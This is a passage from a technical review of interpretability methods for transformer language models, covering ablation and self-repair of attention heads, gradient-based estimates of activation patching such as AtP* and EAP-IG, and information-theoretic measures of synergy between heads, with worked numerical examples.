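The drops add up to far more than 100%, so the types of composition do not contribute separately to the result. The model needs queries and values together. The paper's abstract attributes the composition mainly to "query-key interactions", which fits these numbers poorly, because removing V-composition did over three times as much damage as removing K-composition.

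A drop of 100% is also suspicious. If the model had only lost the information about which name occurs twice, it would choose between the two names at random and be right 50% of the time. An accuracy near zero means that the ablated model systematically gives wrong answers. Subtracting the first head's output is a form of zero ablation, and it probably gave the second head inputs unlike those in training. Replacing that output with the first head's outputs on other prompts would help separate the effect of the lost information from the effect of the unusual inputs.

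### When other components compensate

An ablated head may seem unimportant because other components compensate for its loss. Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers they had found in GPT-2 small and expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Several later heads had begun to copy the correct name, and the negative name movers reduced the logit difference less than before. One of them, L10H7, even began to increase it.

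Wang and colleagues called eight of the newly important heads backup name movers. Four normally behave much like weak name movers, but the others do not. Two of those, for example, attend equally to both names. The researchers suggested that the model had learned to compensate because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

Dropout cannot fully explain compensation, because McGrath and colleagues found it in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They gave the model prompts about facts, such as which sport a person plays, and compared two measures of each layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the predicted token. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is ablated and all later layers respond.

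For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect, even though ablation also deprives later layers of information. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute much more than before, while most other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads.

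#### Self-repair of single heads

Removing an entire attention layer is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated individual heads, and used ordinary text instead of a particular task. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have repaired 0.3.

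Self-repair occurred in many later heads across models of different families and sizes. It was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens. For some tokens, the repair was larger than the ablated head's original contribution, so the model did better without that head. In Pythia-410M, one head had a sizeable direct effect, but that effect had no clear relation to the result of ablating the head.

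Some of the repair requires no other head at all. Let $S$ and $S'$ be the divisors in the final normalisation before and after the ablation. Then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

If removing the head makes the residual stream shorter, $S'$ is smaller than $S$, and normalisation scales up everything that remains. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. Rescaling the original logit adds 0.30, and removing the head's rescaled contribution subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in the divisor therefore offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for around 30% of self-repair. Some self-repair also comes from a small number of MLP neurons that normally counteract the head and do so less once it is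 removed.

The choice of ablation affects this mechanism. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, zero ablation reduced the divisor every time, mean ablation in 98.75% of cases, and resample ablation in 90.66%. For another last-layer head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head's own contribution to that logit had been positive.

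#### Correction in the intact model

Newer work suggests that ablation often reveals a process that was already happening. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream in unmodified models. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer partly reversed the previous layer's output, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Changing the strength of one layer's output also changed the next layer's correction.

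Suppose one layer raises a logit by 1 and the next responds by lowering it by 0.2. Ablating the first layer removes both changes, so the logit falls by 0.8. If the next layer's output is held fixed during the ablation, the logit falls by 1. Both numbers are correct, but only the first includes the next layer's response, so it is worth checking which one a paper reports.

This correction cannot explain the backup name movers in GPT-2, because Patrawala and colleagues did not find it in that model. They also measured whole layers, where both attention and MLPs contribute to the effect, so it is still unknown whether individual heads correct one another in the same way.

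### Why single ablations can miss an influence

Even without compensation, ablating heads one at a time can miss their joint effect. Suppose heads A and B both reduce a name mover's attention to "John". With both heads ablated, the attention score for "John" is 2 points higher than the score for "Mary", and each intact head lowers the "John" score by 6 points. If these are the only two tokens, the softmax gives "John" a weight of about 0.00005 with both heads intact, 0.018 with either one ablated, and 0.88 with both ablated.

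| Heads left intact | Score for "John" minus score for "Mary" | Attention to "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | −10 | 1.00 |
| A only | −4 | 0.98 |
| B only | −4 | 0.98 |
| Neither | 2 | 0.12 |

Each single ablation lowers the attention to "Mary" by about 0.02, which a researcher could easily dismiss as noise. Ablating both lowers it by 0.88. The difference between the joint effect and the sum of the single effects,

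$$\Delta_{AB} - \Delta_A - \Delta_B \approx -0.88 + 0.02 + 0.02 = -0.84,$$

measures how far the importance of one head depends on the other.

Head B sends the same signal throughout this example, so it does not compensate for the loss of A. The attention was so one-sided that either signal was enough. Fixing B's output at its original value and then ablating A distinguishes the two situations. If B normally compensates for A, ablating A has a larger effect with B fixed than with B free to change. In the example above, the effect is the same either way.

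The S-inhibition heads overlap to some extent. When Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside the IOI circuit and all four S-inhibition heads within it, the average logit difference was 0.24. Leaving one of the four intact raised it to between 0.43 and 1.01, depending on the head. Among the name movers, removing L9H6 when L9H9 and L10H0 were already gone increased the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, even though L9H6 directly supports the correct name. A head's importance therefore depends on which other heads are present.

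*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes how Michel and colleagues removed the 144 heads of BERT, an earlier language model, one at a time and found that most contributed little. Some of those heads may be dispensable, but others may only appear so when removed alone because another head does the same thing.

The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all. Wang and colleagues compared the circuit with the full model after removing the same heads from both. The two gave similar results when random subsets or whole groups of heads were removed, but a search for the worst subsets found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several groups, and it was unclear what the circuit was missing.

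Keeping only the supposedly important paths does not solve the problem either. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among five identical components. Any three produce the right result by themselves, so a hypothesis that lists only three has no error, even though the other two also vote.

### How the replacement and the measurement shape the result

An intervention detects only differences between the original input and its replacement. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues demonstrated this with prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which GPT-2 small completes with a number 88.1% of the time. They replaced the outputs of individual heads with outputs from either a prompt with another number or one with random noise added to the number's embedding.

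| Heads replaced | Numerical completions, other number | Numerical completions, noise |
|---|---|---|
| L5H6 | 88.0% | 82.5% |
| L6H1 | 88.3% | 83.9% |
| All heads | 88.1% | 26.9% |

When the replacement is another number, L5H6 and L6H1 seem irrelevant to whether the model continues with a number. With noise, they seem relevant, perhaps because they help the model detect that the token is a number. Both results are valid, but a researcher who wants to know how the model chooses a larger number should use another number as the replacement, so that a number is present in both inputs. Noise can also create an embedding that corresponds to no token, and some of the effect may come from the model's reaction to a kind of input that was absent from training.

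Taking replacement vectors from real prompts reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. The model could produce each vector, but it may not produce them in combination. If a name mover head receives a signal to avoid the first name while the rest of the residual stream indicates that the second name occurred twice, its input contains a contradiction that no ordinary sentence would cause.

The choice of output measure can also hide effects. A head that raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally does not change the difference between them, even if that head is the reason the model predicts a name at all. Averaging can hide effects that are positive on some prompts and negative on others. Researchers sometimes use this deliberately. For example, when a model is asked which of two animals is bigger, a head might favour the more common word. If half the prompts ask for the smaller animal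 instead, that head's contributions cancel, and the remaining effect is more likely to reflect knowledge about animals. The same averaging would be a mistake for a head whose function differs between prompts.

Results can also fail to carry over to slightly different prompts. Wang and colleagues inserted an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", so that the correct name also occurs twice before the model predicts it. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. In these sentences the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary". Path patching on the original prompts could not have revealed this, because "Mary" never occurred twice in them or in their replacements.

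## Gradient estimates of intervention effects

Path patching tests one connection at a time, and even a small model has tens of thousands of them. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, where an edge runs from one component's output to one input of a later component. Of these, 28,512 (88%) run from one attention head to the queries, keys or values of another. The rest involve the embeddings, the MLPs or the final output.

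Larger models and smaller units make the problem much worse. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP\** that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion combinations of MLP neuron and token position on a 1,024-token prompt. Patching each combination would take a separate forward pass, so researchers use gradients to estimate the effects of patching.

### The first-order estimate

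Let $z_u$ be the output of a sending component $u$ on the original prompt and $z'_u$ its output on an altered prompt. The input to a later component $v$ is the sum of all earlier outputs, so patching the edge from $u$ to $v$ adds $z'_u - z_u$ to that input and changes nothing else there. If $L$ is the output measure, such as a logit difference, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{original}} \;\approx\; (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_v L ,$$

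where $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of $L$ with respect to $v$'s input on the original prompt. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, call this method edge attribution patching.

The estimate takes little compute because one factor depends only on the sender and the other only on the receiver. A forward pass on each prompt gives every sender's change, and one backward pass gives every gradient. In GPT-2 small, each edge then needs only a dot product of two 768-dimensional vectors per token. All the edges together take about 25 million multiplications per token, fewer than a single forward pass. In larger models, the dot products can take the largest share of the computation because their number grows with the square of the number of components.

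For an edge into a head's queries, the estimate can also be written in terms of attention scores. With the normalisation held fixed, it equals

$$\sum_{i,j} \Delta s_{ij}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}} ,$$

where $\Delta s_{ij}$ is the change in attention score that path patching would cause. The scores are linear in the query, so this change is exact. The errors come from the softmax and the rest of the model.

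Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with real patching in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The agreement was weak, with an $R^2$ of 0.27. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, and they infer from this that the method makes effects look about twice as large as they are. This inference is doubtful because the low slope mostly reflects scatter. In an ordinary regression, the slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. An $R^2$ of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, so a slope of 0.531 implies that the estimated and real effects have almost the same standard deviation.

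Gradient estimates exaggerate the effects of some edges. When the researchers gradually moved an outlying edge's activation from its original to its altered value, the output measure followed a curve that flattened out rather than the straight line the gradient predicted.

### Saturated attention

The softmax can cause far larger errors. Suppose a head can attend to two positions with scores of 10 and 0, and an earlier head supplies all 10 points. The first position has an attention weight of $A = 1/(1+e^{-10}) \approx 0.99995$. If patching removes the 10 points, the scores are equal and the weight falls to 0.5. The gradient of the weight with respect to the score is

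$$A(1-A) \approx 0.000045 ,$$

so the predicted change is −10 × 0.000045, or about −0.0005. The estimate is about 1,100 times too small. A ranking based on it would place this edge near the bottom, although the edge determines where the head attends.

Starting from the altered prompt produces the opposite error. Both scores are then 0, the gradient is 0.25, and the predicted effect of restoring the 10 points is an increase of 2.5. This is five times the real increase and impossible, because the weight cannot exceed 1. Researchers sometimes measure effects in this direction. For example, *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) restores original activations in a run on the altered prompt.

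*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives a rule for when saturation matters. A small attention weight $\alpha$ becomes large only once its score changes by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is 10 points for the second position in the example. In the paper's measurements, freezing the attention weights preserved 90% of the effect of replacing a whole activation vector, so most of the effect did not depend on changes in attention. An estimate can then match the overall effect of patching quite well but be badly wrong about queries and keys.

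### Recomputing the softmax

The method of Kramár and colleagues, AtP\*, avoids the gradient of the softmax when it estimates the effect of replacing a query or key. For a query, it combines the query vector from the altered prompt with the original keys and computes the new attention weights $A'_{ij}$ exactly. Only the later steps use a gradient:

$$\sum_j \big(A'_{ij} - A_{ij}\big)\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{ij}} .$$

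In the example, the first position's weight changes by −0.5, as it should.

Keys are harder because one key affects the attention of every later position. Recomputing the softmax separately for each of $T$ keys takes time proportional to $T^3$. However, if only the score for position $j$ changes, its new weight has a simple formula:

$$A'_{ij} = \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\log\frac{A_{ij}}{1-A_{ij}} + \Delta s_{ij}\right), \qquad \operatorname{sigmoid}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} .$$

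The other weights change by the same factor, which reduces the time to $T^2$. The correction for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

The researchers tested the method on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In the largest model, they used a prompt about which country Barcelona is in and took replacement activations from a prompt about Beijing. The plain estimate ranked some important components too low, and many of these were queries and keys whose replacement changed the attention weights a lot. Recomputing the softmax corrected most of these errors.

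Kramár and colleagues report how many forward passes it takes to find the most important components, but not how closely the estimated effects match the actual ones. This suits their procedure, which patches the highest-ranked components to measure their actual effects. Patching reveals which of these effects were overestimated, but a component whose effect was underestimated may rank too low to be patched.

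The correction covers only the softmax of the head whose query or key changes, so the estimate can still fail if the effect then passes through the saturated attention of another head. Kramár and colleagues also replaced entire query and key vectors in their experiments, which combines changes from all earlier components. Estimating the effect of individual edges requires recomputing the attention weights for each sender. They discuss how to extend the method to edges but do not test it.

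### Positive and negative effects that cancel

A small error in one path can also cause a large relative error in the total. Suppose a head directly raises the correct logit by 1.0 but also causes a later layer to lower it by 0.9, so the total effect is 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01.

AtP\* addresses this with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time. It then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. In a model with 36 layers, the head in the example would get an estimate of 1.0 when GradDrop blocks the later layer, zero when it blocks the head's own layer, and 0.01 for each of the other 34. The final score is 1.34/35, or about 0.04. This is still below the true effect but nearly four times the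 plain estimate, so the head moves up the ranking.

GradDrop requires as many backward passes as the model has layers, or about half as many if the implementation reuses intermediate results. Kramár and colleagues examined three MLP neurons whose rankings GradDrop improved greatly. The direct effects of two were 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, as would happen if direct and indirect effects cancelled. The third had no direct effect, so this kind of cancellation cannot explain its low ranking without GradDrop, but its indirect effects may have cancelled one another.

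Cancellation usually depends on the prompt, so GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many prompts. In that case, Kramár and colleagues recommend recomputing the softmax for attention components but not using GradDrop. They also take the absolute values of the effects before averaging, so that a component with an effect of +0.5 on half the prompts and −0.5 on the rest does not score zero.

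### Averaging gradients between two prompts

Hanna and colleagues use gradients from several points between the altered and the original prompt. If $x$ and $x'$ are the token embeddings of the two prompts, the score of an edge in their method, EAP-IG, is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big) .$$

IG stands for integrated gradients, an older technique for measuring how much each part of an input contributes to a model's output. With the recommended $m = 5$, EAP-IG computes gradients at five blended inputs instead of one.

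If the score in the softmax example falls evenly from 10 to 0 as the inputs are blended, five steps give an estimated change in attention of −0.25. This is half the true value, but about 550 times as large as the plain estimate. Fifty steps would give about −0.475. In a real model the scores may not change evenly, because blending the embeddings changes every component at once.

This simultaneous change also makes EAP-IG estimate something slightly different from the effect of patching one edge. In the earlier example, two heads, A and B, each lower a name mover's attention score for "John" by 6 points, and removing both would leave "John" 2 points ahead of "Mary". The table gives the estimated loss of attention to "Mary" from replacing A's signal. The last row assumes that both signals fade evenly and that $m$ is large.

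| Method | Loss attributed to A |
|---|---|
| Gradient on the original prompt | 0.0003 |
| Real patching of A alone | 0.018 |
| EAP-IG | 0.44 |

EAP-IG gives A a score of 0.44, half of the joint loss of 0.88, because B's signal fades along with A's. This is far too high as an estimate of the effect of patching A alone, but it is more useful than the correct value for showing that A belongs in the circuit.

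This may help explain the mixed results Hanna and colleagues found on six tasks in GPT-2 small. On every task, EAP-IG scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the results of real patching, higher than that of edge attribution patching scores. But EAP-IG's estimation errors were not consistently smaller, and edge attribution patching better reproduced the ranking of all edges from real patching. EAP-IG was better at identifying roughly the 50 most important edges, which matter most for a circuit.

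EAP-IG also allows a wider choice of output measures. The KL divergence between the patched and original predictions works for any task, but it has its minimum, zero, on the original prompt, so every gradient there is zero and so is every plain estimate. EAP-IG avoids this problem by taking gradients at blended inputs. However, KL divergence treats a change towards the correct answer like a change away from it, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) warns that EAP-IG with this measure can omit components that work against the correct answer. The negative name movers in the IOI circuit are components of this type.

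### Relevance rules

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) takes the same amount of compute as the plain method but changes how the backward pass handles nonlinear steps. Its rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a network's output among its inputs layer by layer. One rule treats the divisor in layer normalisation as a constant. GELU, the MLP nonlinearity in GPT-2, multiplies $x$ by a factor $\Phi(x)$ between 0 and 1, and another rule treats this factor as a constant too.

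Suppose a neuron's input changes from −0.75 to 2, which raises its output by 2.12. The gradient at −0.75 is almost zero, so the plain method predicts an increase of about 0.002. The rule uses $\Phi(-0.75) \approx 0.23$ instead and predicts 0.62, which is closer but still too low.

The table shows correlations with real patching on 100 IOI prompts for five of the eight models in the study.

| Model | Attention outputs: gradient | Attention outputs: RelP | MLP outputs: gradient | MLP outputs: RelP |
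|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.501 | 0.948 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.910 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.471 | 0.622 |

The improvement for MLPs is large, although a few components with very large effects can dominate a Pearson correlation. For attention outputs in GPT-2 small, RelP was slightly worse, possibly because it fixes the divisor. Kramár and colleagues show in a simplified model that fixing the divisor helps when patching turns the whole residual stream vector by a large angle, but often hurts when the change is small, as it usually is for a single head.

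These results provide little evidence about effects through queries and keys, because the experiments used no special rule for attention and took ordinary gradients through the softmax. The saturation error therefore remains. The standard relevance rule for attention would make this error worse, because it treats attention weights as constants. Every estimated effect through queries and keys would then be zero, leaving only V-composition.

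### Adding a second-order term

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) splits the error of the gradient estimate into a quadratic term and a remainder. The quadratic term depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Computing this term for a given change takes only one Hessian-vector product and doesn't require building the whole matrix.

The second-order correction works well when the softmax is moderately curved. If the scores are 1 and 0 and patching changes the 1 to 0, the first position's weight falls by 0.231. The first-order estimate of this fall is 0.197. Adding the second-order term gives 0.242, which cuts the error by about two thirds. With scores of 10 and 0, the second-order estimate is only 0.003, although the true fall is 0.5.

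The paper says the quadratic term dominates the error and justifies the expansion by the smoothness of components such as the softmax. Smoothness limits the third derivative, but the remainder also grows with the cube of the change. For a large change to a saturated score, almost all of the error is in the remainder, so recomputing the softmax is a better way to correct it.

### What the estimates share with real patching

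Even an exact estimate would have the limitations of patching. It would depend on the altered prompt and the output measure, and it would miss heads that affect the output only in combination.

A gradient estimate may leave out some of the compensation that occurs during real patching, because the gradient includes how later components respond to a very small change, while backup name movers respond to the loss of entire heads. The estimate would then be a worse match for the patching result but might be closer to what the patched head contributes in the intact model.

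Agreement also varies between models, so a good result on one may not hold for another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared gradient estimates with real patching in models that turn images and instructions into actions. For one model, $\pi_{0.5}$, the correlation was only 0.089 and not statistically significant. For one type of change to the input, the gradient predicted the largest positive effect, but the real effect was negative.

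Kramár and colleagues check for missed components without patching each one. They patch random subsets of components, compare the average effect of subsets with and without a given component, and calculate an upper limit on the effects that the ranking may have missed. The method works best when component effects are additive. If every pair of components has a fixed interaction, the expected difference for a component is its own effect plus $p$ times the sum of its interactions, where $p$ is the probability of including each component in a subset.

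The researchers used values of 0.01 and 0.03 for $p$. For heads A and B, whose joint removal reduces attention by 0.84 more than the two single removals combined, a $p$ of 0.01 would raise the measured effect of A only from 0.018 to 0.026. The check can therefore find a head whose effect the gradient underestimated, but it would largely miss two heads that can replace each other.

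## Statistical dependence between the activity of heads

Researchers can also look for related heads without changing the model or using its weights. They record how active each head is over many tokens, then use information theory to measure the information that two heads' activity provides jointly. Two heads are redundant to the extent that each provides the same information, and synergistic to the extent that together they provide information that neither provides alone.

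### Redundancy and synergy in two bits

The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ measures how much knowing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$. One bit is the information needed to answer a question with two equally likely answers. In the table, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are each equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| Relation to the target $Y$ | $I(X_1;Y)$ | $I(X_2;Y)$ | $I(X_1,X_2;Y)$ | Type of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
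| $X_1$, $X_2$ and $Y$ are copies of one bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | Redundant |
| $Y$ copies $X_1$, and $X_2$ is independent | 1 | 0 | 1 | Unique to $X_1$ |
| $Y$ is 1 if exactly one of two independent bits is 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Synergistic |

The third target is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the two bits. Either bit alone gives no information about $Y$, but together they determine it.

Most real cases are mixtures. Partial information decomposition therefore splits the total into four amounts:

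$$I(X_1;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1, \qquad I(X_2;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_2, \qquad I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1 + \text{Un}_2 + \text{Syn}.$$

These three equations have four unknowns, so one of the amounts needs a separate definition. According to Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, a common choice is to set the redundancy to the smaller of $I(X_1;Y)$ and $I(X_2;Y)$. The synergy is then the joint information minus the larger of the two.

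An older measure, co-information, avoids the choice but gives only the redundancy minus the synergy, as *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) explains. A pair of heads with three bits of redundancy and three bits of synergy would score zero.

### From head outputs to a score

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies integrated information decomposition, which extends this idea to signals that change over time. It largely follows *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026).

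1. The model answers a question one token at a time. At each step $t$, the researchers record the length of each head's weighted average of values, $a_h(t) = \|\sum_j A_{tj} v_j\|$. Each head thus becomes one series of numbers per answer.
2. They rescale each series to a mean of zero and a variance of one.
3. For every pair of heads, they estimate how much information the two current values give about the two next values, treating the values as normally distributed.
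4. They divide this information into 16 terms, one for each combination of a type of information now (redundant, synergistic, or unique to one head or the other) and a type at the next step. They keep two of these terms.
5. For each head, they average both terms over all its pairs and subtract the redundancy average from the synergy average.

The redundancy-to-redundancy term is the information that either head gives about either head's next value. It equals the smallest of four mutual informations:

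$$\min_{g,\,h}\; I\big(a_g(t);\, a_h(t+1)\big),$$

where $g$ and $h$ can each be either head of the pair. The synergy-to-synergy term is meant to capture information that only the two current values together provide, and that concerns only the two next values together. For example, if two bits change at random but their XOR always stays the same, this term is one bit and the redundancy term is zero.

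Zhang and colleagues call the two terms preservation and composition scores, but their composition score is unrelated to the weight-based one. The term "synergy head" can also be misleading. In *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026), it means a single head that combines visual and language information, not a head that interacts with other heads.

### More synergy in the middle layers

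Zhang and colleagues computed the scores for five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, using ten questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. In their main model, Qwen3-8B, heads with high synergy relative to redundancy were most common in the middle layers, and heads with relatively high redundancy were more common in the outer layers. The researchers infer that outer layers mostly preserve and route information, while middle layers transform it.

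The pattern was less clear in the other models. In Qwen3-4B the synergistic region began early, in Llama-3.1-8B synergistic and redundant layers alternated, and in Gemma 3 12B the region was broad and noisy. All five models have little in common beyond the fact that synergy does not peak in the outermost layers, though Zhang and colleagues count them as showing the same pattern.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues had already found a peak in the middle layers of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, using six types of prompt, from correcting grammar to writing a comforting dialogue. They found a similar peak in DeepSeek V2 Lite, where they measured experts (alternative MLPs within a layer) instead of heads. In Pythia-1B, the peak was absent at the start of training and formed gradually, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

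The two studies together suggest that the pattern isn't specific to maths problems. But they use the same single-number measure of each head and the same decomposition, so any bias in the method would affect both.

### Ablations of high-scoring heads

To test whether the scores identify important heads, Zhang and colleagues set the weights of more and more heads to zero and measured accuracy on GSM8K. They left the first and last layers intact. Accuracy in Gemma 3 12B fell most when they started with the most synergistic heads, less when they removed heads in random order, and least when they started with the most redundant heads. They report similar results for the other four models.

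Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues likewise found that removing heads in order of synergy changed the models' predictions more than removing them in random order, which they repeated five times. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads also reduced accuracy on a harder maths benchmark more than adding noise to random or redundant heads.

In a further experiment, they trained only half of the heads in a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model. With reinforcement learning, training the most synergistic half produced higher accuracy than training a random half (by about 1.4 standard deviations) or the most redundant half (by about 5.0), based on five runs each. With supervised training, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

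This is fairly good evidence that the scores can pick out heads that matter, but not that those heads interact, because a head can be important by itself. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026), for example, ablated three groups of heads separately and in combination, then predicted the effects with a regression. The groups' effects were almost additive, since adding interaction terms to the regression raised the variance explained only from 57.2% to 57.8%.

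Depth could also explain part of the result. If middle layers matter more for maths, heads chosen by any score that peaks there will beat heads chosen at random from the whole model. Comparing high-scoring heads with random heads from the same layers would remove this advantage.

One experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to testing influence. They subtracted an earlier layer's output from a later layer's input, then recomputed only the later layer. The later layer's output tended to change most when the earlier layer was in the middle of the model. Because the experiment tested whole layers, it does not show that pairs of heads with high synergy scores affect each other.

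### How unrelated heads can appear synergistic

Applying the formula to two unrelated heads shows a more basic problem with the synergy-to-synergy term. Suppose head A's current value gives one bit of information about A's next value and none about B's, and that B's current value likewise gives one bit about B's next value and none about A's. Each entry below is the information that the row gives about the column. "Shared" means the smaller of the values for A and B, following the definition Zhang and colleagues use.

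| Current values | Both next values | A's next value | B's next value | Shared by both next values | Row result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared by A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The row result is the first entry minus the second and third, plus the fourth. Combining the four row results in the same way gives the synergy-to-synergy term, which is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2 bits. That is all the information in the system, and twice the value for the bits with a constant XOR. The redundancy term is zero, so this pair looks perfectly synergistic even though the heads are unrelated.

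The error comes from the definition of redundancy. A and B each give one bit about the pair of next values, so the definition treats that bit as shared, although A's bit is about A and B's bit is about B. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) adopts a definition by Bertschinger and colleagues that would count the two bits as unique. The top-right and bottom-left entries and the synergy score would then all be zero.

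Riedl and Rosas describe the smaller-value definition of redundancy as canonical for normally distributed variables and as an upper bound in general. But the argument that it is canonical applies when the target is a single number, and here the target is a pair of numbers.

Middle-layer heads might therefore score high simply because their activity is steady from one token to the next and only weakly related to that of other heads. The Pythia result does not rule this out, since both properties could develop during training. A simple test would pair one head's series from one answer with another head's series from a different answer. Those series cannot influence each other, so any synergy between them would be an artefact. Zhang and colleagues report no such baseline.

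#### The effect of noise

Noise can also change which type of information dominates. *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems* (Liardi, Rosas and colleagues, 2024) studies a target that is the average of two correlated signals plus noise. Its formulas give the following values when only the noise variance changes.

| Noise variance | Redundancy (bits) | Synergy (bits) |
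|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 1.12 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The relationship between the signals and the target is the same in both rows, but the system changes from mostly synergistic to mostly redundant. Dividing by the total information does not help, because it leaves the ratio of synergy to redundancy unchanged. Liardi and colleagues instead compare each value with the values for random systems that have the same total information. Without such a correction, two layers could differ in synergy just because activity is more predictable in one of them.

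### Dependence without influence, and influence without dependence

Even a perfect estimate of dependence would not show that one head affects another. For example, two heads might both be more active on digits in answers to maths problems. Since digits often follow digits, each head's activity would help predict the other's next value, even though both heads are only responding to the same tokens. Heads in the same layer cannot receive each other's output, so one can influence the other only through the tokens that the model generates. The averages still include these pairs.

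One head can also influence another without their recorded activity being statistically dependent. Suppose a head writes a vector $v$ when the first name in a sentence is repeated and $-v$ when the second is. The change of sign may completely change where a later head attends, but the first head's recorded activity stays the same because $v$ and $-v$ have the same length. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that a single number per head is a simplification.

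The synergy score is also partly arbitrary, because the formula uses the vector's length before the head multiplies it by $W_O$. $W_V$ and $W_O can change together in a way that leaves the OV matrix the same but alters the tokens at which the recorded length rises and falls. Rescaling each series to a variance of one corrects this only if the change stretches all value vectors equally. Two models that behave identically on every prompt can therefore have different synergy scores.

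Riedl and Rosas want to reserve the word "emergent" for systems whose parts carry synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes. The target of the scores for heads is instead the heads' own next activity, so a high score does not show that two heads jointly determine the answer.

### Other measures of synergy between heads

*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) appears to contradict the finding of synergy. It reports that every group of three heads tested in BERT, GPT-2 and TinyLlama was redundant. The study represents each head by the positions it attends to most and estimates the mutual information between heads in the same layer over 500 maths problems.

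These estimates probably reflect the sample size more than the heads. Nearly all pairs in BERT's first layer have a value of about 6.215, or $\ln 500$. If a head's list of positions is different for each of the 500 problems, its estimated entropy is $\ln 500$, and so is the joint entropy of any group that includes it. Any two such heads then appear to share all their information, even if they are unrelated. The same explanation fits GPT-2, where one head has a lower entropy. Pairs that include that head would have a value equal to its entropy, and groups of three that include it would have the same value with a minus sign. The reported values are about 5.4 for the lowest pairs and −5.403 for one group of three.

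Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, define synergy and redundancy by intervention instead, which connects them to joint ablation. Let $G(i)$ be the amount by which restoring head $i$ lowers the loss when only a chosen set of other heads is intact, and $G(i,j)$ the amount by which restoring heads $i$ and $j$ together lowers it. The interaction between the two heads is then

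$$G(i,j) - G(i) - G(j).$$

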